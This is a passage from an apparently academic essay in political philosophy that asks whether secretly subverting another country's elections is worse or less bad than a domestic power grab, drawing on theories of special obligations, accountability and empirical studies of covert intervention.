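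The case would be much harder if most Serbs had really wanted Milošević and he would have used another term to persecute a minority. Foreign agents who falsified the count would then have overridden the majority's choice. To justify that, they would have needed Fabre's argument or the claim that the victims' lives outweighed the votes. Serbian officials who falsified the count would have needed the same justification, and they would also have needed an excuse for breaching their duty to the voters.

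In the actual election, the issue was who would choose Milošević's successor. Serbian army officers who forced him to accept the count would have been defending self-government, and so would foreigners who helped them. If either group had then installed a president of its own choosing instead of Koštunica, it would have taken from the voters the same choice Milošević had tried to take.

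## Do ties to compatriots weaken the duty not to wrong outsiders?

Cosmopolitans can accept that a Northland minister owes Northlanders things that Southlanders cannot claim. They disagree with some defenders of national priority about how this affects Southlanders' own claims. On a common view, special obligations add to what people owe their own group without reducing what they owe everyone else. For example, a parent may feed her own child before a stranger's child, but she may not steal the stranger's child's food to do so.

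In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan defends a view of this kind. Everyone has basic duties to everyone else, and special ties supplement them. How far a parent may favour her child depends on what she does to other people. She may buy the child an expensive present even if the money would do more good elsewhere, and most people think she may rescue her own child rather than two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child for organs, even if two of her own children will die without transplants. McMahan expects the limits on favouring compatriots to be stricter, because their tie is weaker than a family's.

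McMahan bases the tie between compatriots on fairness and gratitude, since they benefit from one another's cooperation and from a culture that earlier generations built. Obligations of this kind don't seem to justify harming outsiders, just as owing a benefactor money doesn't justify robbing a passer-by to repay it.

Extra duties to insiders can still leave outsiders worse off, since money that Northland spends on its own hospitals cannot also pay for Southland's. *Associative Duties and Global Justice* (Seglow 2010) discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's objection that when two people give priority to each other's interests, a third person outside the relationship loses out. If justice depends on how much people have compared with others, pointing out that the special duties are additional does not answer this objection.

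But leaving Southland's register alone takes no money, so it conflicts with Northland's obligations to its own people only when harming Southlanders would benefit Northlanders. The question is then how large that benefit must be to justify the harm.

### What states may do only to their own citizens

If shared citizenship strengthened every duty, harming a compatriot would always be harder to justify than harming a foreigner in the same way. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, shows that ordinary legal practice often works the other way round. He uses established law as a rough guide to what people think states may do:

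- A state may tax its citizens on what they earn abroad, but it may not tax foreigners living abroad on their earnings there.
- It may conscript citizens who live overseas. International law traditionally exempts foreigners, even those living in the country, though Goodin notes that the United States has drafted permanent residents.
- If Britain needs a ship to supply troops, it may requisition a British one in Dutch waters but not a Dutch one in British waters, except in an extreme emergency.
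- A state may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, at the expense of citizens downstream, but may not do this to foreigners downstream on a river that crosses the border.
- American law capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have accepted that cap on the damages due to Canadians.

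States also owe their citizens some things they do not owe foreigners, such as protection abroad and a minimum of basic necessities. So citizenship tends to strengthen positive duties while weakening some negative ones. Goodin says that, on the conventional view, not harming foreigners matters far more than helping them.

One explanation is that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Outsiders get none of the benefits, so the club may not impose its burdens on them. Goodin thinks this model describes the pattern well but cannot justify it. A club based on mutual benefit would have to admit foreign workers who contribute for years, but many countries deny them membership. It would also have to exclude people born with disabilities so severe that they will always receive more than they contribute, and most of us are glad that countries don't do this.

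Goodin himself explains special duties as a way of dividing up general ones. If hundreds of people on a beach all rush in to save a swimmer, they will get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, borders assign each person a state to protect them. The state's special duty to its citizens gets its moral force from the duty everyone has to everyone, and more general considerations can override that special duty. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

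On this account, Northland's special responsibility for Northlanders does not permit it to harm Southlanders. A lifeguard assigned to one beach need not watch the next, but still may not drown the swimmers there. Northland also may not take over the choice of Southland's government because it thinks it would choose better. Goodin says that outsiders should let the appointed lifeguard work except in cases of clear and gross incompetence, and that reassigning the job is a matter for another forum.

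McMahan objects that the theory misdescribes special ties, because no parent thinks of responsibility for a child as administrative efficiency. This objection is convincing for families but less so for compatriots. Even if ties between compatriots matter for their own sake, as many nationalists think, one would need a further argument to show that they permit harming outsiders.

Goodin's legal examples also have limits as evidence about morality. States wrote much of this law, and they have a selfish reason to leave one another's citizens alone, since other states can retaliate. The examples mostly concern burdens that a political community may impose for a public purpose. A government's right to tax its citizens does not entitle it to delete them from the electoral register, because that would corrupt the process that authorises the tax. So Goodin shows that people do not generally lose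 protection against a state's harmful acts by being foreigners, but not that deleting foreign voters is worse than deleting domestic ones.

### Pogge on negative duties

In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) distinguishes two kinds of national priority. "Common nationalism" gives more weight to the survival and flourishing of one's own state, culture and compatriots. "Lofty nationalism" gives more weight to the justice of one's own state and to the wrongs its members suffer. Pogge argues that both priorities are "importantly limited in scope".

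On the lofty version, a Northlander with one free evening a week could reasonably spend it campaigning against fraud at home rather than in some distant country. That might seem to support treating the home deletion as more serious. But when Northland's own intelligence service commits the fraud abroad, the injustice is Northland's too, so a citizen who cares especially about their own state's conduct has a special reason to object to it.

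In later work on world poverty, Pogge appeals to a widely accepted ranking of duties that applies when the stakes are equal. The negative duty not to harm others unduly comes first, followed by positive duties, which range from helping one's next of kin down to helping unrelated foreigners. Nationality therefore affects whom to help first, but it does not weaken the duty not to harm. Pogge uses this ranking to argue that rich countries not only fail to help the poor but also harm them by upholding certain global institutions. That argument depends on disputed claims about what causes poverty, but we can recognize that Northland harms the voters it deletes without settling such claims.

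There is good reason to keep nationality out of the top of the ranking. Members of a group can agree to do more for one another because they take on the extra duties themselves, but they cannot agree among themselves to reduce outsiders' protection against them. If they could, any group would gain more freedom to mistreat outsiders just by becoming closer.

### The case for a lower threshold

A defender of national partiality can accept that foreigners have the same claim not to be harmed as compatriots do, and point out that few such claims are absolute. If Northland could prevent a thousand deaths by deleting one foreign voter from the rolls, hardly anyone would forbid it. So some amount of benefit must justify the harm, and perhaps a smaller amount is enough when the benefit goes to one's own people.

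Lazar develops this idea in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, while acknowledging that most philosophers who write about special ties, including Pogge and McMahan, reject it. He imagines a woman who can use a missile to deflect a falling meteor. In the first case, the meteor will kill five strangers unless she deflects it, which would kill one bystander instead, and Lazar thinks she may deflect it. In the second, one meteor threatens five strangers and another threatens her daughter, and she can stop only one. He thinks she may save her daughter. In the third, a single meteor threatens her daughter, and she can only deflect it onto a bystander. Lazar argues that if saving her daughter outweighs saving five strangers, and saving five strangers outweighs not killing the bystander, then she may deflect this meteor too.

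He models the reasoning with invented numbers. The reasons against killing the bystander weigh 1,000, those for saving the five weigh 1,050, and those for saving the daughter weigh 1,100. Saving a single stranger would then count for 210, so the tie makes saving the daughter count about five times as much.

McMahan replies in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* that the meteor cases all involve redirecting an existing threat. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not let doctors save five patients by releasing a gas that kills a sixth, because the doctors would be creating a new threat. Northland's agents likewise create the danger to Southland's voters. McMahan adds that even if a parent may create such a threat to save their child, nobody may do so to save a neighbour, and most compatriots have weaker ties to us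 than neighbours do.

In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar stresses that soldiers act for the whole community as well as for people they know, so a soldier can help parents he has never met to protect their children. Northland's agents might say that they too act for their whole community. But Lazar relies only on close personal ties, such as those between parents and children or comrades in arms, and says that duties between compatriots as such would need a separate defence. His argument also covers only threats to people's vital interests. It does not justify fighting an enemy who threatens only political goods, so it could hardly justify deleting voters to obtain a friendlier government next door.

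Lazar's argument is also weaker where the harm is intended. The meteor in his example kills the bystander as a side effect, while Northland intends its victims to lose their votes. Lazar and McMahan both draw on Warren Quinn, who thought exploiting people was harder to justify than removing them as an obstacle. Northland is only removing an obstacle, because it would be just as well off if those voters did not exist. But lies that win voters over exploit them, because the liar needs their votes. This may be one reason why Barry, oddly, ranks deceptive information above rigging.

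A lower threshold is most familiar from war and self-defence. A minority of philosophers think that people may save their own lives even if doing so creates a deadly threat to a bystander, provided they do not intend the bystander's death. McMahan observes that many people who want wars fought morally still believe a state may put its own soldiers' safety ahead of avoiding harm to enemy civilians. Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *Weighing Lives in War*, defends a similar priority for a country's own civilians, arguing that in a just war they entrust their right of self-defence to the military, which may therefore partly discount the lives of enemy civilians.

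These arguments do little to support Northland's case in peacetime. Northland is not defending anyone against an attack, and Southland's voters are not enemy civilians. They are more like citizens of a neutral country. Frances Kamm thinks soldiers should take even more care to spare neutral citizens than their own compatriots, though other philosophers dispute this. Even in war, *Preferring One's Own Civilians* (2014) accepts some partiality but concludes that soldiers must take on at least a non-trivial risk to reduce harm to civilians, including foreign ones.

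### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that deleting Southland's voters would bring Northlanders 100 units of benefit and cause Southlanders 150 units of harm. If everyone counts equally, the operation does more harm than good. If compatriots count double, the benefit rises to 200, and simply weighing benefit against harm would permit the operation.

But plain weighing treats causing a harm as no worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. Many theories of just war reject this. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), for instance, gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. Suppose inflicting a harm is justified only by benefits at least five times as large. Northland then needs 750 units of benefit and has only 200, even with compatriots counting double. To reach 750, each compatriot would have to count 7.5 times as much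 as a foreigner (5 × 150 ÷ 100).

That is more than a daughter's weight in Lazar's figures. Both sets of numbers are invented, so comparing them can't establish the true weights. But the comparison shows how much partiality Northland would need to justify an operation that does more harm than good.

The table gives the benefit to Northlanders that would be just enough to justify 150 units of harm, depending on who suffers it.

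| Assumptions | Harm to Southlanders | Harm to Northlanders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally, plain weighing | 150 | 150 |
| Compatriots count double, plain weighing | 75 | 150 |
| Everyone counts equally, inflicted harm needs five times the benefit | 750 | 750 |
| Compatriots count double, inflicted harm needs five times the benefit | 375 | 750 |

The double weight makes no difference in the right-hand column because it applies to both the harm and the benefit there. In the last row, a benefit of 500 units would justify deleting Southlanders but not Northlanders. Someone who agrees with Lazar about compatriots can therefore hold that the foreign deletion is easier to justify, even if both deletions in the original case are wrong. Someone who agrees with Pogge would say that the double weight applies when a government chooses whom to help but not when it chooses whom to harm, so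 the figure for both countries is 750.

### Which statist arguments survive

Nagel's and Blake's arguments about distributive justice, and Miller's case for national priority, are compatible with a full duty not to wrong outsiders, because none of them depends on discounting harms to foreigners. Seglow doubts that coercion stops at the border as neatly as Nagel and Blake suppose, but that dispute is about how wealth should be distributed and doesn't bear on sabotage.

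The argument from office still explains whose interests officials should promote. It might even explain why a minister should give Northlanders' interests double weight when drawing up a budget. But it does not show that the minister may use the same weighting when deciding whether to commit sabotage.

A government that owes foreigners less help does not therefore do less wrong by harming them. Positive duties to help are distinct from negative duties not to harm, and Goodin's examples show that a government can have weaker positive duties to foreigners than to its own citizens but stricter negative ones.

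Ties could still make the home deletion worse without making the foreign one less wrong. Seglow mentions that both Goodin and Scheffler think it worse to harm one's own child while rescuing a stranger than to harm another stranger. If citizenship worked the same way, the figure for harming Northlanders would rise above 750 and the figure for Southlanders would not change. Goodin's examples of taxation and conscription suggest that citizenship does not generally work like this. But public office may, because Northland's officials have undertaken to look after the register they corrupt.

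The appeal to danger is partly right. A serious threat raises the benefit of an operation, and a sufficiently serious one might justify even a harm that requires benefits five times its size. Most of that justification comes from the size of the threat and would also apply at home. Nationality affects whether the operation is justified only if compatriots' interests do count for more when a government inflicts harm and the benefit falls between the two thresholds. On the figures above, a trade deal worth 100 units falls well short of both.

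## Who authorised the act, and who can hold anyone to account?

Northland's officials can betray Northland's voters but not Southland's, so only the victims in Northland can complain of betrayal. The victims in Southland can complain that they have no way to vote out Northland's government, whereas Northland's voters can do so if they discover what it did.

### What betrayal adds

An official betrays people by harming them through an office that exists to serve them, even if they never trusted the official. Many voters expect politicians to cheat, but an official who deletes those voters' names from the electoral roll still abuses a power held on their behalf.

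Foreigners can commit betrayal too, since it depends on a person's position rather than their nationality. If Southland had invited Northland's election experts to check its register and they had deleted the names, they would have betrayed Southland's voters.

A government's betrayal of its own citizens may make deleting their votes worse in itself. If so, losing a vote to a foreign government would be a lesser wrong than losing it to one's own. But the betrayal may instead be a separate wrong. The lost votes would then count the same in both countries, and the domestic case would be worse only because it also involves betrayal.

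Betrayal and the loss of a vote can each occur without the other, which suggests that they are separate wrongs. Suppose a backup system restores the deleted names overnight in the home version. Nobody loses a vote, but the officials have still betrayed the voters whose names they deleted. In the foreign version, people lose their votes although nobody has betrayed them. The remedies also differ. A fresh election with a full register would give voters in either country most of what they lost, but Northland's voters would still have reason to want the officials removed from their posts.

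This suggests two wrongs but doesn't prove it, because moral considerations need not simply add up, as Kagan pointed out about matched cases. A nurse who poisons a patient seems much worse than a stranger who does so. Still, "a killing, and an abuse of the patient's dependence" seems to describe everything that is worse about the nurse's act, without making it a worse kind of killing. If so, a person can think the home deletion is worse without thinking that a foreigner's vote matters less.

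### Victims without recourse

A successful power grab often removes voters' remedies against their own government. A general who dissolves parliament and replaces the judges leaves people with little except protest or exile. A foreign operation like Northland's leaves Southland's courts working, but those courts usually have no power over the people responsible.

The family of General Schneider, whom Chilean plotters shot in 1970, sued Henry Kissinger and the United States in an American court. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2005 because it raised a "political question", one that the constitution leaves to the elected branches. Suing in the victim's own country is also difficult. In 2019 a judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the hacking of its computers, because foreign states are generally immune from such suits. Victims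 also may not know whom to sue, as in Illinois.

Northland's officials abuse their own citizens' trust when they seize power at home, whereas when they subvert another country's self-government, they count on its people having no way to hold them to account. Both are wrong, and it is hard to say which is worse.

However, Northland could address the lack of recourse by opening its courts to Southlanders or accepting the judgement of an international tribunal, whereas it cannot undo a betrayal by its officials, even though it can punish the officials responsible. In practice, a government that wants to keep its operations secret will not offer their victims a hearing, so the lack of recourse usually lasts as long as the secrecy. Leveringhaus counts public accountability among the main problems with subverting elections, even for humanitarian purposes.

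### Can voters authorise what they cannot see?

Northland's government might reply that it answers to its own citizens, who elected it, and that its intelligence service acts on their behalf. Colby defends covert action along these lines, arguing that a democratic society must have some secrets and that the constitutional process for making decisions is an ethical one as well as a legal one.

Citizens can approve of undercover policing without knowing the officers' names. Similarly, they could authorise certain kinds of secret operation abroad without authorising each one, by passing a public law that permits those kinds and electing legislators to inspect individual cases.

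Holding the executive to account requires somebody outside it who can check what it does. Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, explains that citizens are supposed to hold officials accountable by monitoring them and deciding whether to re-elect them, so popular sovereignty seems to require transparency. Beitz (1989), in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, treats accountability as crucial and asks whether any form of it is likely to control the unauthorised use of executive power. He notes that the Church Committee, which investigated American intelligence agencies for the Senate in the 1970s, saw a "basic tension—if not incompatibility" between covert operations and a constitutional system.

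The two operations in Chile show how little authorisation such an act can have. In 1964 a committee of officials from several agencies approved all the spending, but Barry finds no indication that Congress approved it or even knew the details. In 1970 Nixon's order for a coup bypassed both that committee's successor and Congress. American voters had elected Nixon, but none of the representatives they had elected to oversee him knew about the plan.

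Gregory Treverton, a political scientist who wrote a history of American covert action, proposed a way to discipline such decisions after the Iran-contra affair, in which officials of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. Treverton (1989), in *Imposing a Standard*, would have a president ask four questions:

- Could the action stand exposure while it is still going on?
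- Does it contradict the government's open policy?
- What signal will it send, to whom, and with what result?
- What will the government do if the first intervention fails?

Northland does badly on all of them. If the deletions are discovered a week before the election, Southland will restore the names, and its opposition will probably gain votes. Northland holds free elections itself and presumably says in public that other countries should too. Other governments will conclude that electoral registers, including Northland's, are fair targets.

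Chile in 1970 shows why the last question matters. The CIA began with propaganda to discredit Allende. When he won a plurality anyway, American officials looked for ways to influence the vote in the Chilean Congress. One idea was for Congress to elect his conservative rival, who would then resign so that Frei could run again. The officials rejected it, and within days Nixon ordered a coup. Each failure led to a more drastic plan, and nobody had considered a coup when the propaganda started.

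These questions are mostly about prudence, and a government whose public was indifferent could easily answer the first. William Webster, who directed the CIA when Treverton was writing, said that its review group asked whether a proposed action would make sense to the American people. The group had no corresponding question about the people of the target country. Treverton does ask how others will interpret an operation, but he treats their interpretation as a reaction to plan for, not as a reason they might be entitled to refuse the operation.

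### What citizens say about secret interventions

Officials could still claim to know what their citizens would approve of. Survey experiments give some idea of whether this is true. They present people with invented situations, vary the details at random, and compare the answers.

*Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three such experiments, run in November 2018 with about 1,000 American adults each. Respondents read about an American decision to intervene in response to either a dictator who tortured his people or a civil war that threatened to spread. The government either told the American public about the operation or kept it completely secret. Respondents rated the decision on a seven-point scale, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded. The table shows how much secrecy and success changed their ratings.

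| What else varied | Secrecy, before the outcome | Secrecy, after the outcome | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the US sent troops, or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Whether polls showed over 80 per cent of Americans opposed | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Troops or money and weapons, with secrecy that experts thought made no difference to the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Americans dislike secrecy, but they dislike failure much more. Going against public opinion lowered approval by about 0.3 points before the outcome was known, but it did not make secrecy significantly more unpopular. Myrick concludes that the public has only a weak preference for transparency.

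If the public approves of a secret operation after it succeeds, that does not mean the public authorised it. If a guest borrows my car without asking and returns it with a full tank, I may be pleased, but I still did not lend it. Approval that depends on the outcome is also a poor check on a government deciding what to do, because every government that starts an operation expects it to succeed.

Myrick's respondents were judging action against a dictator or in a civil war, and they may be less willing to approve of action against a democracy. Crandall, Cox and colleagues argue in *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace* that democracies use covert force against one another because their publics would regard an open attack on a fellow democracy as illegitimate. If they are right, the appeal to implied consent fails in these cases, because the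 government is hiding the operation from people it thinks would object.

Even the public's reluctance may not protect every democracy equally. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy suggest in *Separate but Unequal* that this reluctance depends heavily on racialised assumptions about which countries are democratic, rather than on how those countries are governed. American opinion would then give less protection to a democracy that Americans do not see as democratic.

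Meddling in elections does not seem to be taboo either. In an online survey in late 2020, 42 per cent of American respondents approved of helping a pro-American but anti-democratic party against a democratic party that opposed American policy. Another 31 per cent disapproved, and the rest were unsure. The question didn't specify whether the help would be secret. In a later survey, secretly encouraging a coup was the least popular of five possible responses to a hostile or dangerous party abroad.

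Americans judge interference in their own elections partly by whom it helps. In 2018, Tomz and Weeks asked 2,948 American adults to imagine that China, Turkey or Pakistan had taken an interest in the 2024 presidential election. When the country stayed out, 5 per cent disapproved of its behaviour, and a mere endorsement raised that figure by 35 percentage points. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), they also report that Americans are more likely to condemn the interference and want retaliation when the foreign power sides with the other party rather than their own. In newer work on candidates who seek foreign help, Tomz and Weeks ask whether polarisation makes Americans unusually tolerant, or whether citizens of other democracies would react the same way.

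People do care about foreigners' consent when they are told about it. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked 3,360 US citizens to compare plans for an open military intervention in an imaginary country where the government was threatening a minority with ethnic cleansing. When almost all the minority wanted the intervention, respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan than when almost none did. Raising the chance of success from 50 per cent to near certainty had the same effect. Consent still mattered when nobody expected any civilian casualties, which suggests respondents did not treat it only as a sign of how well the intervention would go.

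This fits a common view in moral philosophy that rescuing people by force is paternalistic if they do not want to be rescued. The experiment concerned plans for open war and the consent of a threatened minority, not of the whole country. But the same principle is very hard to satisfy in covert action. An intervener can secretly ask an opposition movement whether it wants help, as the United States may have done in Serbia, but cannot ask a whole electorate without revealing the operation.

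### What voters have no right to hand over

Suppose Northlanders voted by a large majority in a referendum to delete voters from Southland's electoral roll, and Southlanders knew about it but could not stop it. The deletions would have all the authority Northlanders could give them. But Northlanders cannot give their government a right they never had. No single Northlander has the right to delete a Southlander's name, and it is hard to see how millions of them could acquire it by voting in a referendum that excluded Southlanders.

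A defender could point out that states have rights individuals lack. If I lock a burglar in my cellar for three years, I commit a serious crime, but a court that sends the burglar to prison does not. The usual justifications for such powers, however, are that the state protects the people it governs and, in a democracy, gives them a say in its laws. Northland has no such relationship with Southlanders.

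Self-defence is different, because individuals have a right to it and could ask a government to exercise it for them. In that case the threat justifies the operation, and the referendum only determines who will carry it out. Northland's officials therefore cannot strengthen a weak case for self-defence by adding that their citizens support them.

A referendum does change who is to blame, because Northlanders who voted for the deletions would share responsibility for them. When the operation is secret, most Northlanders are innocent of it. They also have their own grievance, because the government used their money and acted in their name for a purpose it hid from them.

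So the foreign version can also involve a betrayal, though not of the people who lose their votes. This narrows the gap between the two versions but doesn't close it, because Northlanders whose government secretly misuses their taxes abroad can still vote it out at the next election, whereas in the home version the government attacks their power to do so.

### A say for everyone affected

Some democratic theorists would question whether only Northlanders should have had a say. Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that we let people who live together vote together because their interests are usually linked. If so, the effect on people's interests is what matters, and living in the same country is only a rough guide to it.

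Working out who is affected is hard because that depends on what gets decided, which depends on who gets to decide. To avoid this circle, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Few people think this is practical, but the principle could support more modest demands, such as limits on what a country may do to outsiders and compensation for those it harms.

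The principle does not help Northland, because, like MacIntosh's proposals, it would give Northlanders only one say among many.

Arash Abizadeh defends a narrower principle in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argues that coercion subjects one person's will to another's, so a state must justify it to everyone it coerces, through democratic procedures in which they can take part. Border controls threaten foreigners with force, so he concludes that a state must justify them to foreigners as well as citizens. David Miller replies that keeping people out of one country does not coerce them, because they can still go to many others.

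Northland may not be coercing anybody, since it makes no threats and the deleted voters just find that they are not on the list. Its conduct is closer to manipulation, which Beitz discusses using a definition from Goodin's earlier work, as power exercised deceptively and against the presumed will of the people subject to it. The deletions are deceptive, and they go against the voters' presumed will. Abizadeh's reason for giving coerced people a say seems to apply to manipulated people too, since a successful deception also subjects one person's will to another's, and the victim has less chance to resist.

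Under either principle, the home and foreign deletions are both wrong because they take a decision away from people who were entitled to share in it. Northland's voters already have the procedure that the principles call for, though their officials corrupt it, while Southland's voters have no procedure for objecting to what Northland does.

Giving foreigners a say in this kind of covert action would make it impossible rather than acceptable. A government can debate a new tax in front of the people who will pay it, but it cannot ask people to vote on a trick it is about to play on them. In practice, then, a foreigner's right to a say in covert manipulation is a right not to be its target.

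The exception would be consent in advance. Southlanders might sign a treaty that allowed Northland to act secretly against anyone who overthrew their elected government, for example by jamming the plotters' communications. They would not know when or how Northland was using this permission, but they would have given it and could withdraw it once their government was restored. They would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that let Northland delete their votes.

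## Which does more lasting damage?

Neither betrayal nor the lack of recourse settles which deletion is worse, so another possible test is which kind of act does more harm. The Northland case does not separate the two on this test, because the advantage lasts one term in both versions. In real cases the effects can last from a few weeks to several decades.

Even a large difference in harm would not show that voters in one country have a stronger claim to self-government than voters in the other. Two drunk drivers take the same risk with other people's lives, even if only one of them hits somebody. But if one kind of act usually turned out much worse, officials who knew this would need a stronger justification for it, and anyone trying to prevent such acts would have a reason to focus on that kind first.

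### Overthrowing foreign governments

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) counted 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. The covert methods included assassination, sponsoring coups, arming dissidents and secretly supporting election candidates. According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, only 39 per cent of the covert attempts removed the targeted leader. They were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies. These states also had the most self-government to lose.

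Failed operations also did harm. Countries that the United States targeted were more likely to suffer a civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially if the government survived the attempt. Surviving governments were also considerably more likely to get into military disputes with the United States. Most of the operations did not stay secret, according to War on the Rocks (2019).

These results weaken the appeal to danger. A planner who wanted to protect Americans by replacing a hostile government should have expected to fail about three times in five. Even when the United States succeeded, the new governments were as likely to get into military disputes with it over the next decade as governments it had left alone.

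*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examines 70 twentieth-century cases, including open invasions and covert coups, in which a foreign power removed a country's leader. On average, these countries gained little democracy compared with similar countries that kept their leaders. Even sponsoring elections did not change this unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Their policy brief for International Security, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, suggests that replacing only the leader works so badly because the new leader often has little support at home, depends on the foreign sponsor, and would risk losing a free election.

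However, a small gain in democracy is not the same as a loss. A country that moves from one dictatorship to another scores about the same before and after, even though a foreign power has decided who rules it. The study is therefore strong evidence against the hope of spreading democracy by force, but weaker evidence of how much democracy foreign subversion destroys.

*Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to measuring that loss. It uses declassified documents to identify Cold War interventions by the American and Soviet secret services. When the United States propped up a leader, democracy in that country declined significantly in the short and medium term. The estimated effect of Soviet interventions was about as large, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. An earlier version, *Superpower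 Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008), estimated a decline of about 33 per cent for both superpowers.

The damage faded once the intervention ended. This is only mildly reassuring, because some interventions lasted a very long time, and the longer ones had large effects.

### Interfering in foreign elections

Northland's operation is closer to election interference than to a coup. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, found 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in another country's national election, committing significant resources or taking significant risks. Campaign money, smears and specific threats count, but praising a candidate does not. These interventions affected about one in nine competitive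 elections. Nearly two-thirds were secret, and the United States carried out 81 of the 117. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extends the data to 2014, adding 37.4 per cent more cases.

Other estimates are much higher. Bubeck and Marinov, whose earlier figure was one in three, put the share at more than half in a book chapter, *How Election Interventions Work* (2019). They count foreign efforts to make the election cleaner as well as efforts to help a candidate. Pressing a government for an honest vote count supports self-government, so these figures do not measure how common subversion is. Bubeck and Marinov think the worst situation for democracy may be an "election war", in which equally powerful states support opposing sides. Levin found only seven elections in which the two superpowers backed opposing sides.

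On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points. Levin estimated this from 698 elections in 121 countries, allowing for economic growth, the party's previous result and other factors. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average could plausibly be from about 1 to 5.5 points. A shift of three points from the winner to the loser would have changed the result of seven of the 14 American presidential elections that Levin considers, starting in 1960.

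Open interventions moved more votes than secret ones, but secret ones may do more harm later. Malis, Querubin and Satyanath (2020), in *Persistent Failure?*, review further work in which Levin finds that secret interventions raise the risk of later democratic breakdown, while open ones are followed by more domestic terrorism. The first finding fits Fabre's worry about distrust, although it doesn't show that distrust causes the breakdowns.

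Foreign interference can also cut a domestic power grab short. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (2017), Levin estimates that without American help, Koštunica would have finished about level with Milošević in the first round of Yugoslavia's 2000 presidential election. Instead he won outright with 51.7 per cent. Levin thinks Milošević could probably have stolen an inconclusive election without provoking the protests that brought him down.

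Domestic fraud can move at least as many votes as foreign interference does. Malis and colleagues describe a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which the incumbent's vote share was about six per cent lower at polling stations with international observers than at those without. The observers presumably deterred some cheating. But this is only one election, and many people believe the government manipulated it.

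### Recovering from a power grab at home

Most of the evidence on domestic power grabs comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores how democratic countries are. Nord and Lindberg (2025) use its scores to study autocratisation, in which a country becomes significantly less democratic. They count 99 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, and democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them. In recent decades the people responsible have mostly been elected leaders who gradually dismantled democratic institutions while appearing to respect the law.

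Many of these countries recovered. In 46 per cent of the episodes, democracy broke down and then returned, on average within five years of the start of the decline. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) also includes countries that were already undemocratic and became more so. It finds that the decline was reversed in 52 per cent of all episodes, and that 90 per cent of these reversals restored or improved the earlier level of democracy.

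The five-year average makes recovery look faster than it usually is, because it leaves out countries that never recovered and many that recovered slowly. A recovery counts as a turnaround only if it closely follows the decline and is a reaction to it. The working-paper version (2024) excludes Ghana, where Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup on the last day of 1981 and democratisation began only in 1992.

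Some of the recoveries were also brief. Before 1994, 81.8 per cent of countries that returned to democracy stayed at the level they had regained for at least five years, according to *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025). Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

Bianchi and colleagues attribute this partly to what the previous rulers left behind. Poland's Law and Justice party packed the country's constitutional court with loyalists, and after the party lost power in 2023, the court obstructed the new government's attempts to free public media from political control. Sri Lanka's President Sirisena won office in 2015 promising to limit presidential power, but his predecessor's supporters still held posts throughout the state. New leaders may also decide to keep the excessive powers they inherit. So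 a power grab can keep doing damage long after the person responsible has left office.

Bianchi and colleagues also object to treating all turnarounds alike. Argentina's return to civilian rule after its 1966 coup and South Korea's recovery from an overreaching executive look similar on a graph, but they required very different things. An average that combines them doesn't measure how long countries take to recover from coups.

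### Why the two records are hard to compare

Comparing the five-year recovery with the 33 per cent decline does not establish which kind of act is worse, because the studies measure different things and use different rules for including cases.

| Study | A case is included if | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| O'Rourke | The US tried to replace a foreign government during the Cold War | Other countries' attempts, and any that left no record |
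| Levin | The US or the Soviet Union/Russia made a costly effort to help or hurt one side in an election | Other interveners |
| Monten and Downes | A foreign government forced a leader out | Failed attempts |
| Berger and colleagues | A superpower installed or propped up a leader during the Cold War | Failed attempts |
| Nord and colleagues | A country became substantially less democratic | Power grabs that failed or went unnoticed |

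The last row matters most for the comparison. O'Rourke and Levin start with what a government did and then look at the result, so their lists include many attempts that achieved nothing. Nord and colleagues include only cases where a country's democracy score fell, which leaves out failed coups that didn't change the score and makes domestic power grabs look more destructive on average than they are.

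Interveners also choose their targets. Weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. If such a country has a civil war five years after a foreign plot, it might have had one anyway. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of countries have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of those wars the intervention caused.

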